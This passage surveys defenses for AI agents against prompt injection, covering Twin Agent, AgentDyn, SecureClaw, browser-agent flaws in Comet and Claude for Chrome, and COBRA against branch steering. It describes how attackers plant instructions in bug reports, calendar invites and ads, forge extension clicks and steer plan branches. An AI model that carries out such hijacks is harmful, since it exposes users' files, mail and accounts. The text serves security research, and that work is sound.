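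The map-reduce pattern limits what a malicious file can do by giving the model that reads it a narrow job. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files, an instruction hidden in any of them could make it send other documents elsewhere. Under map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker could still get a malicious file sent to the accounts department, but could have done the same by writing an invoice.

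An email assistant is harder to protect, though planning ahead suits it fairly well. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think the sequence of actions should seldom depend on what a stranger has written. The plan needs some flexibility, for instance when the user wants to tell all regular collaborators about a vacation and the assistant must first find out who they are. But a fixed plan can't prevent a leak when the user asks for a reply to an attacker's email. Looking up information and sending a reply are both part of the plan, and the attacker is the correct recipient, but the email could still cause the assistant to include private information in its answer. CaMeL tracks who may read each piece of data, so it could prevent this if its labels show that the attacker may not read that information. This supports Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' advice to combine patterns.

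*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* suggests that, for coding agents, a quarantined model read outside documentation and pass on only a strictly formatted description of the documented functions, with names of at most 30 characters. The agent would lose the explanations and examples that programmers rely on. In a blog post of the same title, Willison (2025) generally admires the paper but wonders whether a creative attacker could fit something harmful into even a 30-character name.

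### Twin Agent's short hints

*Twin Agent* (Hu et al., July 2026) uses a similar length limit as its main defense, letting untrusted text influence the planner only through a short message. Hu and colleagues chose this design because they observed that the newest models are hard to mislead with a short injection, and that an agent often needs very little information to choose its next step.

The system has two nearly identical agents. Only the Safe Agent can carry out actions, and it can't read the untrusted text. The Explore Agent reads that text. Before each step, it reviews what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters, depending on the task. The hint only has to fill gaps, since the Safe Agent already has most of the information it needs. A detector screens each hint for injections, and in the bug-fixing tests a reminder tells the Safe Agent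 to treat hints as background information.

Bug fixing is a good test of this approach, because no one can write the full plan before investigating the bug. Hu and colleagues took 232 bug reports from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software projects, and added injected instructions to create or delete a file. They also ran AgentDojo's standard attacks:

| Test | Agent | Tasks completed | Attack success |
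|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Two agents that can't communicate | 0% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

Twin Agent lost almost no utility overall, although its utility on AgentDojo's Slack tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%. The SWE-bench comparison makes it look somewhat better than it should, because the agent it is compared with receives no information about the bug and so can't fix it. A stricter version of the dual-LLM pattern that passed on a few fixed facts, such as the name of the affected file, might have been a more useful baseline. Twin Agent costs about twice as much to run as the ordinary bug-fixing agent.

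Hu and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on the bug-fixing agent. They used an automated search to develop malicious hints, then put instructions in the bug reports telling the Explore Agent to pass the hints on word for word. In a separate test, the Explore Agent did so every time, which confirms that Twin Agent can't rely on it. In the full test, hints got past the detector in 57 of the 232 cases, and the Safe Agent carried out the attacker's action in 11 of those, or 4.7% of all cases.

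When the researchers ran the 11 cases five more times each, none of the attacks succeeded, and they attribute the original successes to chance. But if each attempt had a 4.7% chance of success, all 55 would still fail about 7% of the time, so the reruns don't rule out a risk of that size. An attacker can benefit from chance by trying repeatedly, since anyone who can file one bug report with a public project can usually file many.

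The researchers also found that longer hints helped the agent fix more bugs but made attacks more likely to succeed, so developers have to experiment to find a hint length that balances the two. Hu and colleagues call the design secure against injection but acknowledge that it has no formal guarantee. A hundred characters can hold a complete instruction, so the protection depends on the detector and on the Safe Agent's own resistance to injection.

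The Safe Agent in the bug-fixing tests also reads the project's files and the output of its commands directly. This is reasonable if only the bug report comes from a stranger, but the agent's design would not stop an injection in a code comment or a test result, two of the places where Bouras and colleagues placed injections.

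## AgentDyn: what strict controls cost on open-ended tasks

When a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the agent can tell from the request alone that it must read the file and then send money. A defense can fix those two steps in advance and block everything else. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan as it works. On the other 91, holding the agent to its first plan does little to hinder it. AgentDojo's emails and web pages also contain few helpful instructions, so a defense can discard every instruction in outside text and still score well on utility. Li and colleagues built the AgentDyn benchmark to remove both shortcuts.

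### A purchase that needs a login code

A user might ask an agent to buy a desk lamp. The obvious plan is to search the shop, put the lamp in the cart and check out. At checkout, the shop's website displays a message that the user must first verify the account with a one-time code it has just emailed. The agent now has to open the mailbox, find the code and enter it, although the user never mentioned email.

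AgentDyn includes checkouts of this kind. The shop's message is an instruction from a third party, and it reaches the agent in the same way as an injection would. Strict defenses can fail here for different reasons:

| Defense | How it restricts the agent | What can go wrong at the checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Tool Filter | A model picks the tools from the user's request before work starts | It leaves out the mailbox, which a purchase did not seem to need |
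| CaMeL | The agent follows a program written in advance | The program has no step for fetching a code |
| Progent | Every call must satisfy rules derived from the request | The rules do not allow reading mail unless an update adds that permission |
| DRIFT | An initial plan sets limits, and a model judges any departure from it | The model does not see that fetching the code is part of the purchase |
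| PIGuard | A filter removes text that looks like an injection | It removes the shop's message |

CaMeL's planner could have written a branch for a login code, but only if it had predicted that one would come up. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026), a position paper, argues that developers can write branches for a few expected problems but can't list every possible one. Agents in changing environments therefore need to revise both their plans and their permissions. This is hard to do securely because attackers also want to change those plans and permissions.

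### Sixty tasks and ten defenses

AgentDyn has 20 user tasks in each of three areas: shopping, GitHub and daily life. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction that the agent must read to finish. The tasks average 7.1 steps and involve about three applications, compared with 3.5 steps and one or two applications in AgentDojo. Combining them with 28 injection tasks gives 560 attack cases.

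Li and colleagues also restricted where the attacker can write. One AgentDojo attack appears in the main text of a woman's personal website, although she has no reason to attack anyone. On AgentDyn's web pages, injections appear only in advertising space, which an outsider could buy. A defense could therefore judge whether to trust text by its position on the page.

The researchers tested ten defenses. The table gives the results with GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model, trained from Llama 3.3 70B to resist injections:

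| Defense | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Protect AI's detector | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
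| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack and completed no tasks. An agent that does nothing would get the same scores, so stopping every attack doesn't by itself show that a defense is good.

In *Evolution Under Fire*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o-mini and also had the user directly request each of the 28 things an attacker might want. CaMeL again completed none of the 60 tasks, but it carried out 13 of the direct requests, so it wasn't simply broken. The undefended agent carried out all 28. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because it needs extensive policies for each area. Better policies might have helped with some direct requests, but a policy can't add a missing step to a program.

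Tool Filter and Progent withheld tools that the agent needed. Li and colleagues found that Progent had trouble assigning permissions when there were many tools, and its errors built up until it blocked almost everything useful. In Wang and colleagues' rerun, Progent could not update its policy, and the agent completed 3 of 60 tasks. Ma and colleagues used a version that did update its policy and still measured utility below 7%, so updates alone do not solve the problem.

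DRIFT did better because it can accept some departures from the initial plan. It still completed only about half as many tasks as the undefended agent.

PIGuard and Protect AI's detector could not distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones and removed both. PromptGuard 2 let the helpful ones through, but whenever it detected an injection, it discarded the tool's entire result, including information the agent needed, so its utility fell from 60.0% to 20.8% under attack. The two prompting defenses discarded nothing but gave little protection.

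Meta SecAlign had the best balance, completing 53.4% of tasks under attack with a 9.0% attack success rate. The Llama model it came from completed only 6.2% of tasks under attack. Training a model to ignore injections doesn't obviously explain that difference, so the two models may also differ in how well they handle tool calls. The 9.0% rate comes from a well-known attack template. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attack to Meta SecAlign, it succeeded in 96% of cases on AgentDojo.

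### How many tasks is one prevented attack worth?

With GPT-4o, DRIFT had higher utility and lower attack success than Progent, Tool Filter, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector, so a company choosing from this table would have no reason to pick any of those four. Choosing between DRIFT and Meta SecAlign is harder.

If a company gives its agent 10,000 tasks and one in a hundred involves an injection, then at the rates in the table, Meta SecAlign would complete about 5,500 tasks and allow nine successful attacks. DRIFT would complete about 3,000 and allow one. DRIFT would therefore complete roughly 300 fewer tasks for each additional attack it prevents. That is a bad tradeoff if the attacks only produce embarrassing emails, but perhaps a good one if they empty a bank account.

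The answer also depends on who is attacking. If attackers adapted to Meta SecAlign and succeeded 96% of the time, while their success rate against DRIFT only doubled, fewer than 30 tasks would be lost for each attack prevented.

*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), which trains models on their own failures, argues that utility without attacks matters more than utility under attack, because attacks are rare and the software can stop an attacked run and tell the user. This favors defenses like the monitor in *AgentWatcher* (2026), which reports 48.3% utility without attacks and no successful attacks on AgentDyn. When Wang and colleagues tested AgentWatcher with GPT-4o-mini, after replacing a part missing from its published code, the agent completed 23 of 60 tasks without attacks. No attack succeeded, but the agent finished the user's task in only 53 of 560 attacked runs. Anyone who can plant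 text where such an agent will read it can therefore stop it from working, which matters for an agent that handles a company's incoming mail. Progent, Tool Filter and CaMeL do poorly even when utility is measured without attacks.

### Confirmation, newer models and stronger attacks

Agents in the first AgentDyn runs often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, for instance before requesting a login code. Li and colleagues therefore told them to complete every task without asking. This made the runs comparable, but it is reasonable for an agent to ask before using a code meant to prove that its user is present.

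Some of the defenses also depend on a user being available. CaMeL can prompt the user about a blocked action, and Progent needs approval before it adds a permission. Progent's requests were rare on AgentDojo but would probably be more common when every task takes an unexpected turn. A test that counted approvals, as Kolluri and colleagues did for FIDES, would be fairer to these designs, though approval would not help CaMeL with a step missing from its program.

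People may also disagree about which instructions are helpful. In one shopping scenario, a friend's email recommends a website that offers discount coupons to people who enter the email address of their shopping account. A careful person might take that for phishing. *AgentWatcher* notes that harmless instructions can be inherently hard to tell from malicious ones, so part of the lost utility may come from caution that some users would want.

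Li and colleagues concentrated on older models because developers have probably trained newer ones on the standard attack. Their appendix covers several newer ones. Each cell below gives utility under attack, then attack success:

| Model | No defense | Progent | DRIFT | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% / 5.0% | 15.0% / 1.2% | 6.1% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.8% / 0.4% | 17.6% / 0% | 17.2% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
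| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.7% / 0.9% | 14.5% / 0.2% | 27.2% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% |

CaMeL scored zero with all twelve models in the study. Progent did somewhat better with newer models, but DRIFT did worse with GPT-5.1 than with GPT-4o. These models all now have successors, which might plan better under the same restrictions.

Adding DRIFT to Claude Sonnet 4.5 would prevent an attack in fewer than 1% of cases and cut the number of completed tasks by more than half, so these figures alone don't justify using it. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against recent models. When they wrote new attacks by hand for AgentDyn's scenarios, the success rate against Sonnet 4.5 rose to 3.0%. Ma and colleagues' automated attacks roughly doubled the success rate against DRIFT, from 3.6% to 7.7% with GPT-4o-mini and from 2.9% to 5.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They had little effect on Progent,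 which left the agent able to do very little for users or attackers.

Wang and colleagues have since achieved a better balance between security and utility by having a language model repeatedly rewrite the agent's harness. They kept versions that preserved utility and attacked the strongest ones with new injections. With GPT-4o-mini, the final harness cut successful attacks from 282 to 17 of 560 and raised the number of tasks completed under attack from 202 to 219. It also worked with a different model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. However, the search used the same AgentDyn tasks as the final test, so the harness may suit those tasks better than new ones.

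### The same defenses on AgentDojo

Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, ran CaMeL and Progent on all 629 of AgentDojo's original attack cases. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, and 24 succeeded against Progent. The table sets their AgentDojo results beside Li and colleagues' AgentDyn results for GPT-4o-mini, the model in Ma and Schmid's main tests. Utility is under attack throughout:

| Defense | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDyn utility | AgentDyn attack success |
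|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 31.5% | 35.7% | 50.0% |
| Progent | 53.6% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 10.3% |
| DRIFT | 52.8% | 2.4% | 19.3% | 3.4% |
| CaMeL | 31.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SecureClaw | 56.6% | 0.6% | Not tested | Not tested |

Two research teams produced these figures with different setups, so small differences mean little, but Progent's fall from 53.6% to 3.8% is far too large to dismiss. On AgentDojo, Progent and DRIFT raised utility under attack, because stopping an injection lets the agent continue with the user's task.

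Both defenses did worse here than in their developers' own AgentDojo tests. Without attacks, CaMeL completed 29.9% of the tasks, far below the 77% its developers reported using o3. Hu and colleagues measured a similar rate with a model weaker than o3.

Shi and colleagues had reported 1.0% attack success for Progent, but they used GPT-4o and some handwritten rules, and left out two hotel attacks. Ma and Schmid's full set includes those attacks, which may account for some of the 24 successes. Ma and Schmid also had to adapt both systems to their test software, and they say their results apply to those adapted versions.

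### SecureClaw's two checkpoints

Ma and Schmid's own system, SecureClaw, lets the model replan freely but keeps it away from sensitive data and from the tools that act on the outside world. In their example, an agent has to send an invoice to the person who approves payments. A trusted program called the gateway stores the invoice and gives the model a reference number and a short summary, which might include the supplier, amount and due date. The summary is produced by fixed rules, without a language model, that cut each text field to 512 characters and replace details like email addresses with tokens.

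The model then proposes sending the invoice to a particular address. The gateway adds the user's identity and other details to form a complete request *ρ*, writes it in a fixed format and computes

*h* = HMAC(*k*, Canon(*ρ*)).

Canon is the fixed format, *k* is a secret key, and HMAC is a standard function that produces a short code from the two. Changing the recipient would change the code. If the policy allows the request, its approval applies only to that code. A second trusted program, the executor, recomputes the code and checks that the approval is recent and unused before it fetches and sends the real invoice. The model can't contact the email service itself, so it can't get one request approved and send another.

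After a refusal, the model receives a hint from a fixed list, such as a suggestion to save a draft and ask for approval. In a test on 50 tasks from another benchmark, these hints raised utility from 70% to 86%, and no attack succeeded.

On AgentDojo, 4 of 629 attacks succeeded against SecureClaw, all using actions that the policy allowed. Three directed such an action at a person or account the attacker chose, and one changed the wrong item in the workspace. The executor verifies that an action matches its approval, but it cannot determine whether the policy should have allowed the action.

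Without attacks, SecureClaw completed 60.8% of AgentDojo's tasks, the same as Progent and less than the undefended agent's 70.1%. Its small lead over Progent under attack depends partly on trusted code that turns tokens back into real addresses before scoring. In separate runs without this step, SecureClaw's utility under attack fell from 52.6% to 44.8%. Including the step is reasonable because a working product would need it to send anything, but the lead is not strong evidence that SecureClaw is more useful than Progent.

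SecureClaw was much better than the other systems at keeping secrets. In a benchmark of leaks from agents that work together, private data escaped in 3% of attacked scenarios (16 of 496), compared with 94% for undefended agents and 72% for DRIFT. This protection depends on the gateway recognizing which data is sensitive. When Ma and Schmid made the gateway miss about 5% of the sensitive fields, protected values leaked in 9% of the scenarios (44 of 496) by a separate measure.

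SecureClaw might handle the lamp purchase better than CaMeL, because SecureClaw's model can read a summary of the shop's message and decide to look for the code. But that summary could also carry an injection, and the policy would then have to distinguish the shop's request from the attacker's. Ma and Schmid's AgentDojo test used static attacks, so it doesn't show whether the policy could do this against attacks adapted to it.

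## Browser agents: logged-in accounts and plans with branches

SecureClaw and Progent check calls to named tools with clear arguments, such as a payment with a recipient and an amount. A browser agent seldom has a separate tool for each job. It looks at a web page, then clicks and types in a browser where the user has already signed in to email, shops and perhaps an employer's systems. It can therefore do almost anything the user can do online, and the effect of each click depends on what is on the screen.

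### Access to every open account

When someone signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a temporary credential to attach to later requests. The site receives the same credential whether the user or an agent clicked. ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks* (2026) relays a warning from the security company Zenity about Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. Because the extension stays logged in, Claude has continuing access to services like Google Drive, Slack and a company's internal tools under the user's identity.

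A GitHub user can create a token that grants read-only access to a single repository, but ordinary logins rarely have such limits. Someone who signs in to a mailbox can read, send and delete email, and so can an agent in the same browser.

Browsers also keep websites apart, so a page on one site can't read the user's mail on another. An agent that reads one tab and types in another can carry data across that barrier, as people do when they copy and paste, although people choose what to copy.

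Anthropic's Claude for Chrome lets users grant or revoke access to particular websites, and it asks before high-risk actions such as publishing, buying or sharing personal data (Willison, 2025). Willison thought this approach showed the most awareness of the risks so far, but he still predicted it would fail because ordinary users can't reasonably be expected to judge those risks. Limiting the agent to certain sites reduces what an attacker can reach, but an agent that handles email still needs access to the mailbox. The extension left beta in August 2026 and is open to all paying customers, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026).

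### PleaseFix: a calendar invitation and the user's files

Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, has a built-in agent. On March 3, 2026, Zenity (2026) disclosed two exploit chains in Comet, part of a family of flaws in such browsers that it named PleaseFix. In both chains, the agent trusted content from an outsider, such as a calendar invitation, while doing a routine task for the user. Zenity calls the first chain zero-click, although the user had to ask the agent to do something, as was also the case in EchoLeak.

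In the first chain, the agent had permission to open files on the user's computer and visit outside websites. An attacker could steal the contents of those files while the user still got the expected answer. In the second, the agent could work with a password manager such as 1Password. An attacker could steal individual passwords or take over the whole 1Password account without exploiting a flaw in the password manager.

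Any browser will display a local file if the user enters its address. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, the technical report on the first chain, explains that this is normally acceptable because the browser opens the file only when the user asks. Comet's agent inherited this ability, so a model that reads text written by strangers could now decide when to open a file, based on how it understood its task.

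Zenity reported the file flaw on October 22, 2025. Perplexity classified it as critical and chose a deterministic fix that stops the agent from opening local files, regardless of the model's output, but still lets the user open them. The first patch, issued on January 23, 2026, missed another way of addressing the same files. Zenity found the gap four days later. Perplexity issued a second patch on February 11, and Zenity confirmed two days later that it worked.

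The gap is typical of rules that list what is forbidden. A rule listing the kinds of address the agent may open would probably have avoided it, because it would block everything else. Either kind of rule causes users little inconvenience, since most browsing doesn't involve local files. Perplexity also made the agent ask for confirmation more often before sensitive actions, which Zenity Labs considers useful but weaker.

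The password chain is harder to judge because Zenity says Perplexity addressed the problem in the browser before the disclosure, but doesn't explain how. 1Password confirmed that the root cause was in Comet. Blocking local files would not be enough, because the agent used the password manager within the user's authenticated session. Logging in to websites is also much more central to a browser agent's work than opening local files.

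Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, says PleaseFix is "not a bug" but an inherent vulnerability in agents. Zenity sells security for agents, so it has an interest in that view. The claim seems too strong for the file access, which Perplexity removed much as it would fix any other bug. It fits the agent's access to accounts better, because a browser agent would lose most of its purpose without that access.

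### Claude for Chrome: a forged click

In July 2026, Manifold Security disclosed a flaw in Claude for Chrome that involved no injected text. The extension has nine fixed tasks that can be started by a click on Anthropic's website, claude.ai. Three of them read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the extension did not check whether the click came from the user or from another extension. Any other extension that could run code on claude.ai could therefore start a task.

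By default, Claude asks before acting, so the user would still have to approve the task before Claude read anything. A user can instead choose "Act without asking", and the task then runs immediately. Manifold scored the flaw 7.7 out of 10 (high) in the default mode and 9.6 (critical) in "Act without asking" mode. The click, the task and the accounts are the same in both modes, so the added danger comes entirely from the agent's permission to act without approval.

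The flaw worked with Opus, Sonnet and Fable, so the models' improvement on Anthropic's injection tests offers no protection against it. The instructions Claude follows in this attack are Anthropic's own, so a filter that looks for text from third parties would find none. For the same reason, Manifold's classification of the attack as indirect prompt injection is misleading.

The attack can be understood as a confused deputy problem, the term the security company LayerX used for an earlier flaw in the same extension. An extension with permission to change pages on claude.ai but no access to Gmail gains authority over the mailbox through Claude.

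LayerX had reported that earlier flaw, ClaudeBleed, on April 27. It let any extension, even one with no special permissions, give Claude instructions. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's May 6 fix added approval steps for privileged actions. That month, Anthropic also restricted outside callers to the nine tasks. LayerX called the repair partial because it left the root cause in place. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) makes a similar criticism, that the task list did not change who could make requests. The restriction was still an improvement because attackers could no longer write the instructions.

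Manifold reported the forged click on May 21. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day, then closed it, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem as part of ClaudeBleed. On July 7, Manifold found the relevant code unchanged, eight releases after the version it first reported. The Hacker News unpacked the current release and confirmed this. As of July 14, Anthropic had released no patch and published no response. Manifold's proposed fix was one line of code that rejects clicks made by software.

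Manifold also reported that a setting in the address of the extension's side panel could make the panel start with approvals turned off. A red warning appears only after the session has started. Anthropic closed this report too, arguing that only the extension can set the address and does so only for tasks that the user has chosen to run unattended. This finding is less urgent than the first, although TechRadar groups them together, because nobody outside the extension can currently exploit it. It could become serious if a later bug let a web page choose the address, so Manifold recommends that the panel always start in the mode that asks for approval.

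In March 2026, researchers disclosed ShadowPrompt, a flaw that let any website give Anthropic's browser extension instructions as though the user had typed them. The Cloud Security Alliance traces the flaw to the extension's trust in every claude.ai subdomain, one of which hosted another company's faulty component. The extension's security therefore depended partly on code that Anthropic didn't write. Anthropic has patched the flaw.

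### The same intrusion in five products

In September 2026, the company Forever Security described how one malicious extension could take over the AI assistants in five products. Each assistant accepted commands from a particular web page, and an extension that could alter the page could send commands as well. The consequences differed, as a table in The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) makes clear:

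| Product | Read local files | Use camera and microphone | Direct the agent | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | Yes | Yes | No | 8.8 |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| Microsoft Edge | No | No | Yes | 4.2 |
| Opera Neon | No | No | Yes | None |
| Claude for Chrome | No | No | Yes | None |

Comet was the worst case because its agent had the broadest powers, including access to browsing history. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January, and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw in July. The findings for the other three products rest on Forever Security's own account.

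The severity scores don't reliably show which flaws are more dangerous. A flaw in Edge that let an extension direct the agent received a score of 4.2, while Manifold gave its own, narrower finding in Claude for Chrome at least 7.7. Different organizations set these scores and may have assumed different things about what the agent could access.

All of these attacks require the victim to have installed a malicious extension, which makes them less likely than attacks that need only an email. The researchers demonstrated them but found no real victims. The damage can extend beyond the browser, however. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* (November 2026) describes a flaw in Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending work from a phone or browser to an agent on a computer. An extension that controlled claude.ai could make the agent run code on that computer, even if the extension was on a different machine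 signed in to the same account. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman notes that other Claude features also let a website direct an agent on a computer.

### Planning for a screen the planner can't see

The dual-LLM pattern, in which the planning model never reads untrusted text, seems unsuited to browser agents because they ordinarily look at the screen before every step, and almost everything on it may come from strangers. In January 2026, Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to browser agents by having the planner write instructions for each situation it expects.

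Suppose a user asks for a museum's opening hours. The planner has no information about whether a browser is already open, whether the site will display a cookie banner or where the hours appear, so its program contains branches. The program closes a cookie banner if one is visible. It reads the hours if the first page shows them and otherwise looks for a page about visiting. A quarantined model that can interpret images describes the screen, and a separate check compares the description with the condition in the program and returns yes or no. The interpreter then follows the corresponding branch. As in the original CaMeL, the planner never receives the description.

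CaMeL's plans averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches on AgentDojo, but 41.1 calls and 39.7 branches for computer use. Roughly half of each computer-use plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran. To reduce the planner's work, Foerster and colleagues put common routines, such as dealing with cookie banners, in its standing instructions. Their method, NOVA, required every plan to observe the screen, verify an assumption and only then act. The small open model UI-TARS completed 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts with NOVA, compared with 11 without it.

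### Results on OSWorld

OSWorld is a benchmark of practical computer tasks in programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. Foerster and colleagues tested each protected agent on a set of tasks that the unprotected version appears to have solved:

| Model that operates the screen | Tasks in the set | Completed on the first attempt | Completed within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
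| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (41.7%) | 39 (65.0%) |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (28.9%) | 48 (63.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28.4%) | 62 (56.9%) |

The paper's headline claim, that the design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, comes from the last cell, where a task counts as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. That fairly measures what the planner can do, but a user buying a train ticket can't let the agent try five times and keep the best result. On the first attempt, the protected agent completed 28% of the tasks.

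The unprotected Claude was also weaker than it could have been, because the researchers stopped it after 15 steps to save money. It scored 37.7% on the whole benchmark, compared with a published 58.1% at 50 steps. However, choosing tasks the unprotected agent had solved leaves out any that only the protected agent could do.

The paper also reports an improvement of up to 19% for small models. UI-TARS scored 24.4% alone and 29.0% with the new design, but the second figure counts tasks solved within three attempts. Both figures include 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as solved by default. Without those, UI-TARS solved about 60 of 339 tasks alone, and the protected version solved 51 on its first attempt and 77 within three. Protection therefore seems to have slightly reduced utility per attempt, while independent plans made further attempts worthwhile.

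Performance depended mostly on the planner. On the 60-task set, the three protected agents scored within four percentage points of one another after five attempts, even though the models operating the screen differed greatly. GPT-5 did best of the nine planners tested on a smaller set, completing 12 of 17 tasks. Weaker planners often left out the branch the agent needed.

The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES completed a similar share of tasks but used 29.6 times as many, because it called the planner with the full history at every step.

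### Branch steering

Unlike a fixed sequence, a plan with branches is vulnerable to branch steering, an attack in which untrusted content influences which approved branch the agent takes. The attacker adds no instruction and no new action.

For example, suppose a user asks an agent to buy printer paper from the office's usual supplier if it costs at most $50, and otherwise from a second shop. Someone who can make the agent misread the first price can send the order to the second shop. The interpreter will not detect the attack, because the plan contains both purchases and the user authorized the second one if the first price was above $50. In Foerster and colleagues' demonstrations, content in advertisements diverted the agent to other websites.

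CaMeL usually relies on data policies, such as a list of people who may receive a document. An email tool has a named recipient, but a click has only a position on the screen, and the same click could open a harmless tab or confirm a bank transfer. Foerster and colleagues therefore left out such policies and tried redundancy. One defense compared the screen with the page's underlying code, and another used a second model to check the first one's answer. Attacks got past both. Narrow checks missed some attacks, while broader ones raised so many false alarms that the agent became much less useful.

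Branch steering is more limited than ordinary injection because the attacker can use only actions that the plan already contains. It is easiest in routines common to many tasks. Misdirecting a bank transfer would require the attacker to predict a much more specific plan and cause several coordinated mistakes.

### COBRA: limits for each branch

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defense called COBRA. It checks the requests that clicks cause the browser to send to websites, along with any calls to MCP tools, rather than trying to interpret the clicks themselves.

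Before the agent sees any untrusted content, the planner writes its branching program and limits which websites each branch may contact, which tools it may use and which values it may send. In the printer paper example, the first branch could send an order only to the usual supplier, for at most $50. If the agent misreads an $80 price as $40, COBRA blocks the order as long as the request itself contains the price. If the user has left out an important value, COBRA asks for it before work begins. An outer branch's limits also apply inside inner branches, and a branch's permissions end when the agent leaves it.

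COBRA doesn't guarantee that the agent takes the right branch, because a false value can still select a branch if it satisfies the limits. An attacker might therefore steer the order to the second shop, though the agent could pay only what the user had allowed there.

### The STEER-Bench results

Zingrillo and colleagues built STEER-Bench to test this defense. Its 101 tasks, from bank transfers to changes in medical doses, yield 199 attack cases and 138 cases without an attack. Attacks succeeded in 94.4% of cases against a standard agent, 89.5% against a plain dual-LLM agent and none against COBRA. For each group of attacks, the researchers also turned off the part of COBRA that the group was designed to test. The overall attack success rate then rose to 87.6%, so weak attacks alone don't explain COBRA's result.

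The first two rates cover fewer cases than the third. The paper says that only 74 attack cases can run on ordinary agents, but its averages match the results for the separate groups only if they cover 179 cases. Five of the groups total exactly 74 cases, and for those alone the first two rates would be about 86% and 85%. The plain dual-LLM design does badly on either set of cases, which is unsurprising on a benchmark built around its main weakness. The standard agent was UI-TARS, a small model, so its 94.4% rate is weak evidence about current commercial browser agents.

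COBRA retained 97% of the plain dual-LLM agent's utility on tasks without an attack. It wrongly blocked legitimate actions in 4 of the 138 cases. This doesn't mean that COBRA completes 97% of what an unrestricted agent can. For that comparison, Zingrillo and colleagues used 361 tasks from OSWorld-MCP, a version of OSWorld with added tools, and allowed up to five attempts at each:

| Models | Ordinary agent | COBRA |
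|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS alone, or with GPT-5 as COBRA's planner | 85 (23.5%) | 133 (36.8%) |
| Kimi K2.5 in every role | 152 (42.1%) | 92 (25.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in every role | 184 (51.0%) | 140 (38.8%) |

The improvement in the first row coincides with the use of a much stronger planning model. When the model stayed the same, COBRA completed about a quarter fewer tasks with Sonnet 5 and two-fifths fewer with Kimi K2.5. An attempt still ends when the plan lacks a branch it needs, much as the unexpected login code stopped CaMeL on AgentDyn. With GPT-5 and UI-TARS, merging five plans into one program raised the number of tasks COBRA completed on the first attempt from 78 to 105, and the average cost per task from $0.33 to $0.59.

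### Whether the attackers could adapt

Zingrillo and colleagues did not test COBRA against fully adaptive attackers. They assume an attacker who knows how COBRA works but can't see the plan or adapt to it, and they report no automated search for better attacks. Foerster and colleagues had assumed a stronger attacker, who knows the user's task and can roughly predict the plan. That assumption seems realistic for common tasks, since an attacker can give the same request to a similar planner and study the plans it writes.

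As with CaMeL, an adaptive attacker would gain little from better-worded injections. The attacker would more likely look for harmful actions that the limits allow, and the researchers' tests on other benchmarks suggest where to find them.

COBRA's largest gap is in restricting what an agent does within a single website. To do this, it needs a description of the site's operations that the user has approved, and websites rarely publish one. Without it, COBRA can only control which sites the agent contacts. On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents, COBRA without descriptions blocked all 5 attacks that led to another site, but all 14 that misused the same site succeeded. With descriptions, it blocked all 19. The OSWorld-MCP tasks had no such descriptions, so those utility figures were measured under the weaker protection.

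Zingrillo and colleagues wrote a program that explores a site and drafts a description of it. The drafts included every necessary operation for 18 of 25 tasks in one test and 18 of 26 in another. The site's owner is better placed to write and maintain the description, but may have little reason to, especially if the site earns money from ads that only people look at.

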